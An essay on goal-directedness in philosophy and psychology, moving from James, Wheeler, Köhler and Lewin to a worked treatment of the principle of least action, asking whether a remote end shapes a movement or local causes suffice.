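# Goal-directedness as a property of a system: how a remote end can fix the direction of a movement

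## What does it mean to say that a movement is directed toward an end?

Goal-directedness is a property of some movements and of the things that make them. A movement is goal-directed when its course depends systematically on an end it has not yet reached. A bacterium swimming to its food, a person walking to the post office and a torpedo homing on a ship all seem to move in this way. The older name for the subject is teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Almost everyone agrees that some things keep arriving at the same place, but there is disagreement about what makes them do so and which of them count as goal-directed.

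In the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James illustrated movement toward an end by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings sprinkled on a table fly to a nearby magnet and stick to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card for as long as the magnet stays there and never travel around the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall in the way, he climbs it or finds another way around. James wrote that with Romeo "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely," whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accidents.

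James drew the same contrast with air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an inverted jar, although a short dip toward the rim would free them. A frog in the same spot searches about, swims down, and comes up outside the jar. Swimming down takes the frog farther from the air, so we could not predict it by assuming that the frog simply goes up.

That stroke also raises a problem, because the frog has not yet reached the surface when it turns downward, and a future event cannot act on present muscles. The frog must be moved by present causes, such as its need for air, the glass against its nose and the state of its nerves. Yet someone who knows that submerged frogs head for the air can usually predict where it will be in a minute without knowing anything about its nerves, while someone who knows only that glass has just touched its nose has little to go on.

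James's own solution was that an intelligent agent already has an idea of the end, which helps determine what the agent does. Because the idea exists before the action, nothing has to act backwards in time. But this covers only creatures with ideas. The biologist McShea, in *Teleology*, includes cells migrating through an embryo among the things whose goals seem to act backwards in time to direct them, and few people would say those cells have an idea of their destination.

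This appearance of backward causation did teleology a lot of harm. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, argued that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause that comes later than its effect, and that scientists then rejected the useful notion of purpose along with that definition. Decades later, the biologist Ernst Mayr still listed backward causation among four reasons why biologists argue over teleological notions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, his other reasons were that these notions involve a special life-force, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and imply minds where there are none. Colin Pittendrigh had tried to avoid the suspicion in 1958 by introducing the word "teleonomic". In a passage that Boris Hennig quotes, he argued that one can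 recognise and describe end-directedness without treating the end as an efficient cause, the kind that produces a change. That seems right, but it still leaves end-directedness to be explained.

### Three senses of "remote"

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "remote", which can mean distant in space, later in time, or many causal steps away. Juliet behind her wall is distant in space, but she exists now, and her voice can carry over the wall. The lovers' meeting is later in time and does not yet exist when Romeo sets out. In a tight coil of two hundred dominoes, the last may stand a few inches from the first and fall only seconds after it, but it is still 199 causal steps away.

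Only an end that is remote in time seems to require causation to run backward. A distant object can affect a movement through light, sound or scent, and a long chain of causes can still run forward in time. These senses of "remote" are easy to confuse, so it matters which one a writer means. The psychologist Raymond Wheeler used "remote end" for the place or condition where a movement would come to rest. In *The Laws of Human Nature*, Wheeler (1932) held that a falling apple's remote end is settled before the fall begins, and that the apple is responding to its future. However, the centre of the earth is already there when the apple starts to fall, and only the apple's approach to it is in the future.

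### A mover on a grid

In a simple example, a machine moves around a board of twenty-five squares, with columns A to E running from west to east and rows 1 to 5 from south to north. It moves one square at a time, never diagonally. A lump of sugar on E5, the north-east corner, gives off a scent with a strength of 8 on that square and one less for each step away, so the strength on A1, the opposite corner, is 0. The machine moves to the neighbouring square with the strongest scent, provided that the scent there is stronger than on its current square. If two squares tie, it takes the one farther east.

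The *goal-state* is the state, or set of states, toward which a behaviour is said to be directed. Here the goal-state is that the mover is on E5. If the mover could eat the sugar from an adjoining square, the goal-state would be that it is on any one of three squares. A *local cause* is one that acts on the mover at its present place and time, such as the difference in scent between its own square and the next. Although the scent came from the sugar, the sugar is not a local cause of the step while it is several squares away.

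The mover ends up on the sugar whichever of the twenty-five squares it starts on. This is *plasticity*, reaching a course toward the goal from many different starting points. If the mover is flicked from D3 back to B2, it sets off again and reaches the sugar. This is *persistence*, returning to a course toward the goal after a disturbance. McShea credits both ideas to Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff, and gives an everyday example of persistence, in which someone still gets to the post office despite a newspaper in the driveway, a phone call and a closed road.

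An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system settles into, and its *basin* is the set of starting states that lead there. On the open board, E5 is the only attractor and its basin is the whole board. Adding two low walls along the north and east sides of D4, which stop the mover but let the scent over, makes D4 a second attractor. A mover that enters D4 finds stronger scent only across the walls, so it stays. The basin of D4 is D4 itself plus A4, B4 and C4, from which the mover runs east along row 4 into D4. The other twenty-one squares still lead to the sugar.

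The last two terms come from decision theory and machine learning. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. On A1, where east and north tie, this mover's policy gives east a probability of 1; a mover that broke ties by tossing a coin would give each direction a probability of one half. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent is taken to pursue, for instance 1 for ending on E5 and 0 for ending anywhere else. Unlike the scent, which is in the air over the board, these numbers are an observer's summary of the behaviour, and there may be nothing inside the mover that corresponds to them.

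### Finishing, functioning and being designed

Where a movement ends is weak evidence that it was directed there, because anything that stops must stop somewhere. Suppose a second machine has no sense of smell, and its clockwork moves it four steps east and then four steps north. If it starts on A1, it takes exactly the same path as the scent-follower and finishes on the sugar. Observing that one run would not distinguish the two machines. They differ in what they would have done if they had started on another square or been knocked off course.

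Even persistence and plasticity may not be enough to make a state a goal. The scent-follower stuck on D4 returns there if somebody nudges it west, and it reaches D4 from three other squares, so it shows persistence and a little plasticity toward D4. Yet it would be odd to call D4 its goal. An attractor therefore need not be a goal-state, at least in the ordinary sense of "goal".

Having a biological function is different from being directed toward an end. On one family of accounts, which an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* calls etiological or backward-looking, a trait's function consists in the past effects that helped organisms with the trait to be selected. In this sense a sharp front tooth has the function of cutting food, though the tooth is not moving toward an end. Romeo's pursuit of Juliet, which ends with both of them dead,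 is clearly directed toward an end, but it is hard to identify a function for that particular pursuit. Explanations of function and of direction also cover different periods of time. Selection over many generations can explain how a bacterium came to have machinery for finding food, but, as McShea points out, selection does not steer the bacterium while it swims.

Similarly, a machine can be designed for a purpose without its movement being directed toward an end. Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is carefully designed to have no aim. A clock serves a purpose, but its hands are not working toward any final condition. A gun also serves a purpose, but anyone can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different, because pursuing the target is part of its own operation. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a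 goal as a "final condition" in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. They counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to such a condition. They admitted that this wording was vague, and it also leaves a lot to the interpreter.

All these versions of the idea descend from Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of cause in the *Physics*: what a thing is made of, its form, the source of its change, and its end, or "that for the sake of which". If a man walks about in order to be healthy, health is the end, or final cause, of his walking. The source of the motion is a separate cause, so health does not have to set him moving. *Aristotle on Causality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a final cause does not need a mind either. Rain may nourish corn by coincidence, but front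 teeth regularly come up sharp and molars broad, as the animal's feeding requires, and Aristotle thought coincidence could not explain that regularity. Natural selection now can, so his argument has lost much of its force. He also counted a last stage as an end only if it was the best one, and thought it absurd of a poet to say of someone who had died that he "has the end for the sake of which he was born."

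### Four changes an experimenter can make

An experimenter can interfere with a movement and see what changes, so the further complaint from biologists and philosophers that claims about goals are untestable seems too strong, at least for movements. Besides the scent-follower and the clockwork, we can imagine a third machine, a planner, that carries a map of the board showing the sugar and any walls. It works out the shortest open route before each step, and it sets off only when its store of sugar is low.

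**Displacing the mover** shows whether its course was settled at the start or depends on where it now is. If the clockwork starts from A1 and is lifted from D1 to B3 after three steps, it takes its one remaining step east, turns north at C3, and ends up pushing against the edge of the board at C5, two squares from the sugar. The scent-follower and the planner both recover from the same displacement. A single displacement tests persistence, and a long series from different squares tests plasticity and maps the basin. The test cannot show how a machine recovers, and a marble in a round dish would also pass it.

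James's test is to block the mover's path. If the two walls go up just after the mover enters D4, the scent-follower stays there, like the filings behind their card. The planner, once the walls are on its map, steps south to D3, where the scent is weaker, and goes round by E3 and E4. The test shows whether a mover is ready to move away from its goal in order to reach it, which is what separates Romeo from the filings. One escape proves little, because a machine that moved at random whenever it got stuck would also get free eventually. A planner should go round promptly and by a short route.

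An experimenter can also take away the mover's usual means and leave the route open. In the stock case, which James reports, a headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes the acid off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes argued that mere machinery would only have swung the stump through the air, which James says does sometimes happen. James declined to decide whether their conclusion was right. The result does show that the means can vary while the end stays the same, even in a headless animal, but it is much less clear that it shows a purpose in the spinal cord.

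**Moving the goal** shows whether its present position still influences a movement already under way. If we move the sugar to A5 while the mover is on C1, and let the scent settle into its new pattern, the clockwork still goes to E5. The scent-follower turns north and then west and finds the sugar. The planner goes to the wrong corner unless something corrects its map.

A movement can be directed at a target even if it doesn't follow the target when it moves. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a snake may strike at a frog, or a frog at a fly, without using any information from the prey after the strike has begun, because the movement is too quick for nerve impulses to correct it. Such a strike is aimed, but it misses a target that jumps aside. When a movement does follow its target, the way it follows also helps show how it is directed. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts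 to, whereas a cat runs toward the place where the mouse is about to be.

The experimenter can also make the goal worthless by filling the mover's store somewhere else and then putting the mover back on A1, with the sugar still on E5 and its scent unchanged. The clockwork and the scent-follower move as usual, but the planner stays where it is. Unlike the other changes, this one tests whether the movement depends on what the end is now worth to the mover. The experimenter has to alter the worth away from the board and watch the first run afterwards, because a mover that has revisited the sugar may have learned that the trip no longer benefits it. A mover that fails the test may still have had the goal once, as when someone drives to the office out of habit on a day off.

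It is hard to see how anyone could run this last test on James's filings. If someone demagnetises the magnet, the filings lie still, but that removes the local cause of their movement. The test would need a magnet that pulls exactly as hard as before but has become less valuable to the filings.

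## How did field psychologists make the goal a condition of the whole situation?

James distinguished iron filings from Romeo. Some forty years later, a few psychologists tried to remove the distinction by arguing that the same laws govern a falling apple and a hungry person. They belonged to the Gestalt school or worked close to it. The school began in Germany shortly before the First World War and took its name from the German word for a form or shape. In *Gestalt Psychology Today*, Wolfgang Köhler (1959), one of its founders, recalled the puzzle behind it. Playing a melody in a higher key changes every note, yet we still hear the same melody, so the melody must depend on how the notes are related.

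A movement might depend in the same way on relations across the whole region where it happens. A *field* is a quantity or structure that is spread over a region and influences whatever lies within it, such as the scent over the board of twenty-five squares. Its *gradient* at a point is the direction and steepness of its change there. On square C3, for example, the scent gets stronger by one for a step north or east. Wheeler, at the University of Kansas, extended the idea very far.

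### Wheeler's apple

Wheeler's main example is an apple hanging on its branch. The apple's weight is a relation between the apple and the earth, not a property of the apple alone, and the same relation gives the apple its potential energy. When the stem breaks, the apple falls toward the centre of the earth along a line that depends on the positions of both. Wheeler imagined a tunnel through the earth, in which the apple would drop past the centre, swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts, and finally stop at the centre. The ground prevents this in practice, but Wheeler was referring to that resting place when he wrote in *Biological Organisation*, the chapter of his 1932 book that sets out his laws, that the remote end "is established before movement commences".

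For Wheeler, a single arrangement of apple and earth determines the pull on the apple, its path and its resting place. If the arrangement were different, all three would change. The end of the fall is therefore explained along with its beginning and direction, and doesn't have to be added afterwards.

Wheeler's argument about ends rests mainly on five of his eight laws. By the *law of field properties*, a whole has properties that its parts lack, as water has properties that hydrogen and oxygen do not. By the *law of derived properties*, parts also get properties from the whole, as the apple gets its weight. By the *law of determined action*, the whole governs what its parts do. Wheeler took this to an extreme and held that causes run only from a whole to its parts, never from one part to another. He thought that when one domino seems to knock down the next, we are forgetting the gravitational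 system that makes them fall.

Wheeler's *law of least action*, a loose version of a principle from mechanics, is that objects generally take the route that is shortest in time. He cared less about the route itself than about the fact that a route can only be shortest if it has a start and a finish. His *law of configuration* is that no isolated event acts on another. Every event is a response to a total situation, and a movement is one unit in time, much as a melody is. Wheeler concluded that the first inch of an apple's fall cannot explain the second, any more than yesterday's sunrise explains tomorrow's. To explain either inch, we have to look at the system in which the apple falls.

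The board of twenty-five squares shows what is right about this. We could work out where the scent-follower would stop from the pattern of scent alone, without letting it out of its box, so the end is a feature of the whole pattern before anything moves. Wheeler sometimes came close to saying this. He wrote that the goal and the tension that starts a movement imply each other, but that neither accounts for the other and the system supplies both.

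At other times he went much further, claiming that the whole surrounds the apple in time as well as in space, and so contains the apple's future along with its past. He concluded that "the future, as much as the past, controls the present". He applied this to growing bodies, to people and to evolution, which he described as progress toward a remote end. This goes well beyond the apple argument, which doesn't show that the stopping itself helps cause the movement.

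### From the stream to the cupboard

Wheeler compared a chemist who works for months toward a discovery with a stream running down from a spring. The stream backs up behind obstacles, spills over them and keeps going until it finds its level. He argued that we call the chemist's work voluntary and the stream's flow involuntary only because we can see the stream's whole course at once, while in our own lives we are still moving toward our goals. The comparison captures a kind of persistence, but no stream climbs a ridge because there is lower ground on the other side. James's frog does something like that when it swims down to get out from under the jar.

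In the salamander's case, the end lies in the animal's later growth. Wheeler drew on the biologist Coghill, who studied how salamander embryos begin to move. At first the whole body curls, and separate movements of the legs, head and jaws come later. The young animal lunges at a fly before it can move its head and jaws separately. A little later it can seize and crunch the fly but still can't swallow it. Wheeler thought that only a reference forward to the later stage could explain this.

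A more ordinary explanation may be that the nerves and muscles for snapping simply mature before those for swallowing, and salamanders that grew in this order lived to breed. A surgeon could help test this by keeping the swallowing muscles from developing. If the animal still lunged and snapped on schedule, that would show that the earlier stage does not depend on the later one.

Wheeler reported no such experiment. He described work by Carmichael, who kept frog and salamander embryos under anaesthetic for days while others made their first awkward attempts to swim. Once the drug was gone, the anaesthetised animals swam just as well. This is good evidence that swimming can develop without practice, but it doesn't show whether a future end helps direct that development. Wheeler held that a cosmic plan guarantees that growth reaches its end, as gravity guarantees that an apple falls, but another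 of his examples seems to count against this. Chicks that are fed by force improve at pecking for about two weeks without any practice, but then stop pecking altogether and will die with food in front of them.

Wheeler's best case is probably eye movement. An infant's eyes will follow a moving candle from any starting position, though each position calls for a different combination of muscles. Following the Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, Wheeler argued that this can't depend on a separate nerve pathway for each movement, because there are endlessly many movements. He pointed out that vision is sharpest at the centre of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In his account, a bright spot away from the centre sets up a tension in the system, which ends only when the eyes have turned so that the light falls on the centre.

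One condition therefore covers all the movements. The goal-state is a relation between the eye and the candle, so the eyes may come to rest pointing in any direction. The condition also belongs to the eye before any movement starts, as Wheeler wanted. But at each moment, the eyes turn because of where the light is falling at that moment.

When a hungry person walks to the cupboard, the end has an inner aspect, which is a relaxed, balanced state of the nerves and muscles, and an outer aspect, which is the food. Stomach contractions set up a tension, and the movements that relieve it bring the person to the cupboard. The refrigerator or a box of candy in another room would do as well, so Wheeler pictured the person as living in many related gravitational systems at once.

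The inner aspect helps with a case that has no counterpart in James's filings. Somebody who has just eaten has no tension to relieve, so the cupboard no longer attracts them, although the food is still there. Wheeler also claimed that relaxing and reaching the food coincide, and that they are two descriptions of one process. But a person may find the cupboard bare, or stop feeling hungry halfway there. It is hard to see how Wheeler could then say which of the two was the goal.

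In a later chapter, *The Laws of Learning*, Wheeler gave better evidence that an end can stay the same while the means change. The psychologist Karl Lashley operated on a monkey's brain to paralyse its left arm, and the monkey learned to open a latched box with its right hand. After the left arm had recovered, Lashley paralysed the right one, and the monkey opened the box with its unpractised left hand. Like the headless frog that wipes with its other foot, the monkey could do the same thing in more than one way. Wheeler concluded that the learning belonged to the monkey and not to any particular set of nerve pathways.

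The same chapter also shows what may be the most awkward consequence of Wheeler's laws, that nothing can make a mistake. He held that no act begins until its remote end has been established, and that every act takes the best route its conditions allow. So a young robin that topples over on the ground has done exactly what its present state of growth required, and hasn't failed to walk. Wheeler accepted this and denied that there is any trial and error in nature. He was right that we shouldn't explain a beginner's movements by a standard that applies only to an expert. But if whatever a mover does is exactly what its end required, we can never say that it was after one thing and got another, and being able to say so is part of the reason for attributing a goal to it.

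### Köhler's systems that settle

Köhler also compared minds with physical systems, but he was more careful about what the comparison proved. In *Gestalt psychology* (1929), he described a drop of water in a narrow pipe. Pressure is higher on one side of the drop than on the other, and the walls leave it only one way to go. In open water, without the pipe, the surrounding water presses on the drop from all sides, and the drop moves in the direction of the resultant, the sum of all those forces. The resultant changes as the drop moves and the water around it changes.

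He thought that psychologists explained orderly behaviour entirely by fixed nerve connections, either inherited or learned, as if forces left to themselves could only produce disorder. Yet many physical systems become orderly without anything to guide each part into place. If several straight wires are hung at odd angles and a current runs through them, they turn until they are parallel. Oil in a liquid of the same density forms a sphere without a mould. The planets keep to their courses without the crystal spheres that ancient astronomers thought carried them.

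At every instant, one resultant force acts at each point in the system. Together, the changes these forces produce bring the system nearer to a balance. Inertia can carry parts of the system past the balance, but where friction uses up their motion, the system finally comes to rest or reaches a steady flow. Köhler, following the physicist Ernst Mach, explained that the result tends to be orderly because the internal stresses balance more completely in a regular arrangement than in an irregular one.

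In such a system, the end belongs to the whole. No bit of oil is heading for a particular spot on the sphere, and we couldn't work out that the oil will form a sphere by studying one bit on its own. Köhler explains the sphere by present forces alone, because each part responds to the situation it meets at each stage, whereas Wheeler might say that the sphere was the remote end before the oil began to move. Köhler also let the parts affect one another, as when each drop of water presses on its neighbours, while Wheeler allowed causes to run only from the whole to its parts. Köhler expressly denied that his idea was connected to vitalism, the belief in a special life-force. A sphere of oil is very different from a person who wants something, however, and Köhler was chiefly trying to explain how we come to see an orderly visual field.

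### Lewin's life space

Kurt Lewin, who had worked in Berlin with Köhler, applied field ideas to motivation. In *Principles of Topological Psychology* (1936), he argued that behaviour depends on the *life space*, which is the person and the surroundings as they exist for that person at the time. A child's life space includes a monster she believes is under the bed, but it doesn't include an open gate as a way out if she hasn't noticed it.

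The life space consists of *regions*. A region may be a place, such as the kitchen, or an activity or condition, such as being at school or having passed an exam. It has a positive *valence* if it attracts the person and a negative one if it repels them. Valence depends partly on the person's needs. It produces *forces*, each with a strength and a direction, that tend to move the person toward or away from the region. A *barrier* is a boundary that resists movement from one region to another.

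Suppose a small girl is standing inside a horseshoe-shaped fence. Her doll lies a metre in front of her, beyond the closed end, and the opening is two metres behind her. We can divide the scene into four regions: the inside of the fence, the opening, the path along the outside, and the spot beside the doll. Each region borders the next in the list. The inside also borders the spot beside the doll, but the fence forms a barrier between them.

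At first the girl sees only the doll and the fence. The doll has a positive valence, so a force pulls her toward it, straight through the fence. The fence holds her back, and she leans on it and stretches out her arms. To reach the opening, she would have to move away from the doll, against the force. Lewin therefore expected that a very strong attraction could make a detour harder. After several failures, the fence may take on a negative valence and the girl may wander off. This could help her, because she may notice the way round once the doll attracts her less.

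Now suppose she does notice it. The four regions become a connected path in her life space. Lewin defined the direction toward a goal by the first step of the path that leads there, and he called a space with such directions *hodological*, from the Greek word for a path. The first step toward the doll is now the step to the opening, so the force that had pressed her against the fence turns her away from the doll to get it. Her direction has changed because the layout of her situation has changed, though the doll hasn't moved and she may want it no more than before. Lewin filmed a toddler with a similar problem, who wanted to sit on a stone but kept circling it because sitting down meant turning away from it.

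This describes well what Romeo can do and the filings cannot, but it risks being circular. If the only evidence that the girl's life space has changed is that she walks round the fence, the change doesn't explain why she does so. We would need some other sign, such as a pause and a look along the fence, followed by a smooth run to the doll. Köhler had already looked for such signs when he set detour problems for animals.

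### Does the future do anything?

Lewin disagreed with Wheeler about time. He held that only the present field acts, and he called this the principle of *contemporaneity*. In a 1943 paper on how to define the field at a given time, he expressed it in a formula:

*B*ᵗ = *F*(*S*ᵗ)

Here *B*ᵗ is behaviour at time *t*, *S*ᵗ is the situation at that time, and *F* is the rule that connects them. The formula includes nothing earlier or later. For example, to find out whether the floor of an old attic will hold us, we can look into how the builders made it, or we can test it now. The floor's history matters only because it affects the present state of the boards.

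A future goal can enter the formula only as something present in the person's situation now. A student revises for next month's exam because she already expects to take it. Her expectation would have the same effect if, unknown to her, the school were about to cancel the exam.

Wheeler agreed that past experience does not account for present conduct, but he thought the future helps account for it. We can test this by imagining a different future with the same present. Suppose a hungry man sets off for the cupboard, and his brother will empty it before he arrives but hasn't yet thought of doing so. The man's future is now different, but there is no reason to expect his first steps to be different. Nor is there any reason to expect an apple to start falling differently because somebody is going to catch it.

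Wheeler could reply that by the remote end he means where the movement would come to rest if nothing interfered with the system, not what will in fact happen. This is sensible, but it makes the remote end a fact about the system's present arrangement, which is all Lewin needs. Lewin seems to me to have the better argument, at least about causes.

Wheeler and Lewin also differed about what the arrangement includes. Wheeler treated the person as part of a physical system, which is itself part of a larger one. Lewin meant the situation as it exists for the person, so a child who doesn't notice an opening in a fence may stay where she is, just as she would if there were no opening.

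### Blindfolded on a football field

Brigden (1934), one of Wheeler's students, tried to apply these ideas to human movement. His doctoral work at Kansas, *The dynamics of spiral movement in man*, examined how people walk when they can't see. He called it a direct test and outgrowth of "these latter works", but it isn't clear whose ideas he meant, because he had just mentioned Lewin and a colleague named Brown, and before them Wheeler. However, his starting assumptions about organised systems and future ends are very close to Wheeler's.

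Brigden blindfolded twelve people in a first round and thirty-nine in a second. In the second, he started each walker from the middle of a football field, with a watch fixed to one ear so its ticks could set the pace. He followed a few feet behind and drew the path on a chart. The walkers went at different speeds, sometimes relaxed and sometimes tense. Sometimes he told them to walk in the easiest way without paying attention to direction, and at other times to walk in a straight line or toward a sound.

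All fifty-one participants walked in spirals. The spirals averaged 228 feet across when participants paid no attention to direction and 326 feet when they tried to walk straight. The wider spirals were closer to a straight line, and Brigden concluded that a more definite goal produces a more direct course.

Brigden also had people walk toward a ringing bell from fifty feet away. They swung from side to side, and the swings got smaller as they came near. One walker reported that the sound seemed at first to come from an area about fifteen feet long, which had shrunk to about eight inches across by the time he was three feet away. Brigden then had four people point at the bell from different distances. They missed by a few degrees on average, and the angle changed only slightly with distance. An error of four degrees is about three and a half feet at fifty feet, but only about four inches at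 five feet. So he described the goal as an area whose size is proportional to its distance from the walker.

This result gives a clear sense in which a goal depends on the relation between a person and a place. A walker who keeps turning toward wherever the bell now seems to be, and who locates it more accurately when closer, would take the same narrowing path, so the end need not shape the walk in advance.

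The evidence for least action is weaker. Brigden argued that a spiral takes less energy than a straight line for someone who can't see, and he measured the pulses of five walkers. They averaged 77.8 beats a minute when trying to walk straight and 64.8 when ignoring direction at the same pace. The difference may be due only to the effort of concentrating. He also appealed to the curvature of space-time, which makes a planet's path a kind of spiral, but a walker pushes off from the ground with each step and so doesn't move freely as a planet does. A simpler possibility is that a blindfolded walker's sense of "straight ahead" drifts slightly as he walks.

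No walk could have counted against the law of the shortest path as Brigden understood it. He reasoned that either some behaviour fails to follow the shortest path or there is only one path a movement could take. He chose the second for the sake of consistency, so whatever route a walker took was the shortest one under the conditions. He treated awkward results similarly. Tension should have made the paths straighter, but it widened the spirals of only 55.5 per cent of the walkers and narrowed those of 33.3 per cent. Brigden explained that the second group had turned their tension inward and it held them back. When he gave five other people no instructions except to keep their blindfolds on, one of them moved about for most of the five minutes. Brigden took this to mean that people without a goal set one up for themselves.

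His better result, the difference between 228 and 326 feet, came from comparisons that didn't depend on this reasoning. But it fits Lewin more easily than Wheeler. A person told to walk straight ahead has no particular place to reach, so the task the walker had in mind at the time made the paths straighter. The walkers kept going until Brigden said "Stop", and he counted the word as the achievement of their end. Where each of them stopped therefore depended on when he spoke, and it is hard to believe that the field had fixed that place before they took their first step.

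## Does a movement need its end, or do local causes suffice?

Wheeler argued for remote ends mainly from his law of least action, since a quickest route must have a finish. In *Biological Organisation* he conceded that light sometimes takes the slowest route, but he didn't think this mattered, because a slowest route must also have a finish.

The idea goes back to Pierre de Fermat, who showed in 1662 that light passing between air and water takes the path of least time. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, borrows an illustration from the physicist Richard Feynman. A lifeguard who wants to reach a swimmer quickly should run along the beach before going in, because she runs faster than she swims. Light bends at the water's surface in the same way. The lifeguard can work out her route, but Feynman asked how light could find its own: "Does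 it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?"

Wheeler's version of the law isn't true for thrown apples. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity's acceleration as ten metres per second squared, an apple thrown at ten metres a second, 30 degrees above the horizontal, lands 8.7 metres away after one second. Thrown at the same speed but at 60 degrees, it lands in the same spot after 1.7 seconds. Both flights obey the laws of motion, but they can't both be the quickest. The principle physicists use concerns a different quantity.

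### The action of a ball

A moving ball has kinetic energy *T*, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. It also has potential energy *V*, which is its mass times its height times the strength of gravity. Physicists call the difference between them, *T* − *V*, the *Lagrangian*, or *L*. The *action*, *S*, is the total of this difference over the whole flight:

*S* = ∫ (*T* − *V*) d*t*

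In the form named after the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, we fix where and when the ball starts and finishes, and compare all the ways it could get from start to finish. The ball's actual path makes the action *stationary*, which means that, to a first approximation, a very small change to the path doesn't change the action. Height is stationary in the same sense at the bottom of a valley and at the top of a hill.

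Suppose a ball with a mass of 1 kg leaves height 0 and is back at height 0 two seconds later, with gravity at 10 metres per second squared. We can try paths of the form

*y* = *ct*(2 − *t*)

where *y* is the height in metres, *t* is the time in seconds and *c* is the greatest height, which the ball reaches after one second. All these paths start and finish where they should. The ball's velocity is 2*c*(1 − *t*), so the action is

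*S* = ∫₀² [2*c*²(1 − *t*)² − 10*ct*(2 − *t*)] d*t* = (4*c*² − 40*c*)/3

| Greatest height *c* (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −28 |
| 4 | −32 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 6 | −32 |
| 10 | 0 |

A higher path gives the ball more potential energy, which lowers the action, but the ball also has to move faster to get up and down in time, which raises it. The action is lowest when *c* = 5. The path is then *y* = 10*t* − 5*t*², so the ball leaves the hand at ten metres a second, slows down steadily, stops five metres up and falls back, as a real ball does.

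So far the calculation seems to support Wheeler. We fixed the end, compared whole flights, and got the right path. *Causality in Physics* (2026) describes the principle as "almost teleological" at first sight, as if a particle knew all its possible paths and chose among them.

### From the whole flight to each instant

The table compares only a few paths of one shape. To compare the ball's path with every other, we can add a small wiggle *h* to it. The wiggle can have any shape we like, provided that it is zero at the start and at the finish. Writing one dash for a rate of change and two for the rate of change of that rate, so that *y*′ is the ball's velocity and *y*″ its acceleration, we find that the wiggle changes the action by

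∫ (*y*′*h*′ − 10*h*) d*t* + ½ ∫ (*h*′)² d*t*

Integration by parts turns *y*′*h*′ into −*y*″*h*, because the wiggle vanishes at both ends. The change is therefore

−∫ (*y*″ + 10)*h* d*t* + ½ ∫ (*h*′)² d*t*

When the wiggle is tiny, the second integral is far smaller than the first, so the action is stationary only if the first integral is zero for every possible wiggle. If *y*″ + 10 were above zero for just a tenth of a second of the flight, we could choose a wiggle that made a small bump during that time and did nothing the rest of the time, and the integral would not be zero. So *y*″ must equal −10 at every instant.

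The argument also works in reverse. If the acceleration is −10 throughout, the first integral is zero for every wiggle. The second is never negative, so for this ball the stationary path has the least action.

The same steps work for other Lagrangians, and they lead to the *Euler–Lagrange equation*, which Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange worked out in the eighteenth century:

d/d*t* (∂*L*/∂*y*′) − ∂*L*/∂*y* = 0

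For the ball, *L* is ½(*y*′)² − 10*y*, and the equation becomes *y*″ + 10 = 0, which is Newton's law for a falling body. A condition on the whole two-second flight has become a condition on the ball's acceleration at each moment, and it doesn't refer to any other moment.

In the 1690s, the mathematician James Bernoulli was looking for the curve down which a body would slide most quickly from one point to another. As McDonough (2009) explains in *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*, Bernoulli saw that every part of such a curve must itself be the quickest way between its own two ends. If some part were not, replacing it with a quicker one would make the whole descent quicker. The same reasoning applies to shorter and shorter parts, until each part depends only on what is immediately around it.

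### Who supplied the end?

When we set the problem, we required the ball to be back at height 0 after two seconds. An acceleration of −10 leaves two constants in the path undetermined, and we fixed them with the heights at the start and the finish. We could instead have used the height and speed at the start, 0 metres and 10 metres a second. We would have got the same path, *y* = 10*t* − 5*t*², without specifying that the ball comes down.

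*Between Laws and Models* rejects final causes in mechanics chiefly because the starting positions and velocities, together with the Euler–Lagrange equations, determine the whole path in the way ordinary causes would. According to *The ABL Rule and the Perils of Post-Selection* (2026), a final condition in this kind of mechanics merely indicates where the trajectory ended up "on its own".

We could also have chosen a different finish. After a second and a half the ball is 3.75 metres up and falling. If we make that the finish, the principle gives the same path up to that point, and the same is true for any other point on the path. If being the finish in a least-action calculation made a place the ball's goal, every point on its path would be a goal.

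We also control the landing through the throw. To make the ball land after 2.4 seconds, we have to throw it at 12 metres a second. We can't arrange the landing first and get the speed of the throw as a result.

Some recent work removes the fixed final position from the principle. *From Exact Space-Time Symmetry Conservation to Automatic Mesh Refinement* (2026) calls fixing it "acausal", since if we knew where a particle was going to be, we would hardly need to solve for its trajectory. The alternative, named after Schwinger, Keldysh and Galley, uses two copies of the path, which start from the same known conditions and must agree at the final moment. As *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (2025) points out, this requires the copies to meet but does not fix where. *A fresh look at boundary terms in Einstein-Hilbert gravity* (2026) likewise says the method refers only to initial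 data. We can therefore have a principle about whole paths that doesn't specify a destination, which Wheeler thought was impossible.

### An apple that never arrives

Wheeler needed a physical resting place, not just an endpoint written into a calculation. But Hamilton's principle, in its usual form, applies to conservative forces, which don't drain a system's energy as friction does. With only gravity acting, an apple in Wheeler's tunnel would swing from one side of the earth to the other and back for ever, passing through the centre at great speed without stopping.

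Wheeler's apple settles at the centre because the air in the tunnel slows it down. *Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* includes that sort of resistance in an action principle by using the doubled paths, and so doesn't fix the final state. This is awkward for Wheeler, because the usual principle, which does fix the final state, leaves out the friction that brings things to rest.

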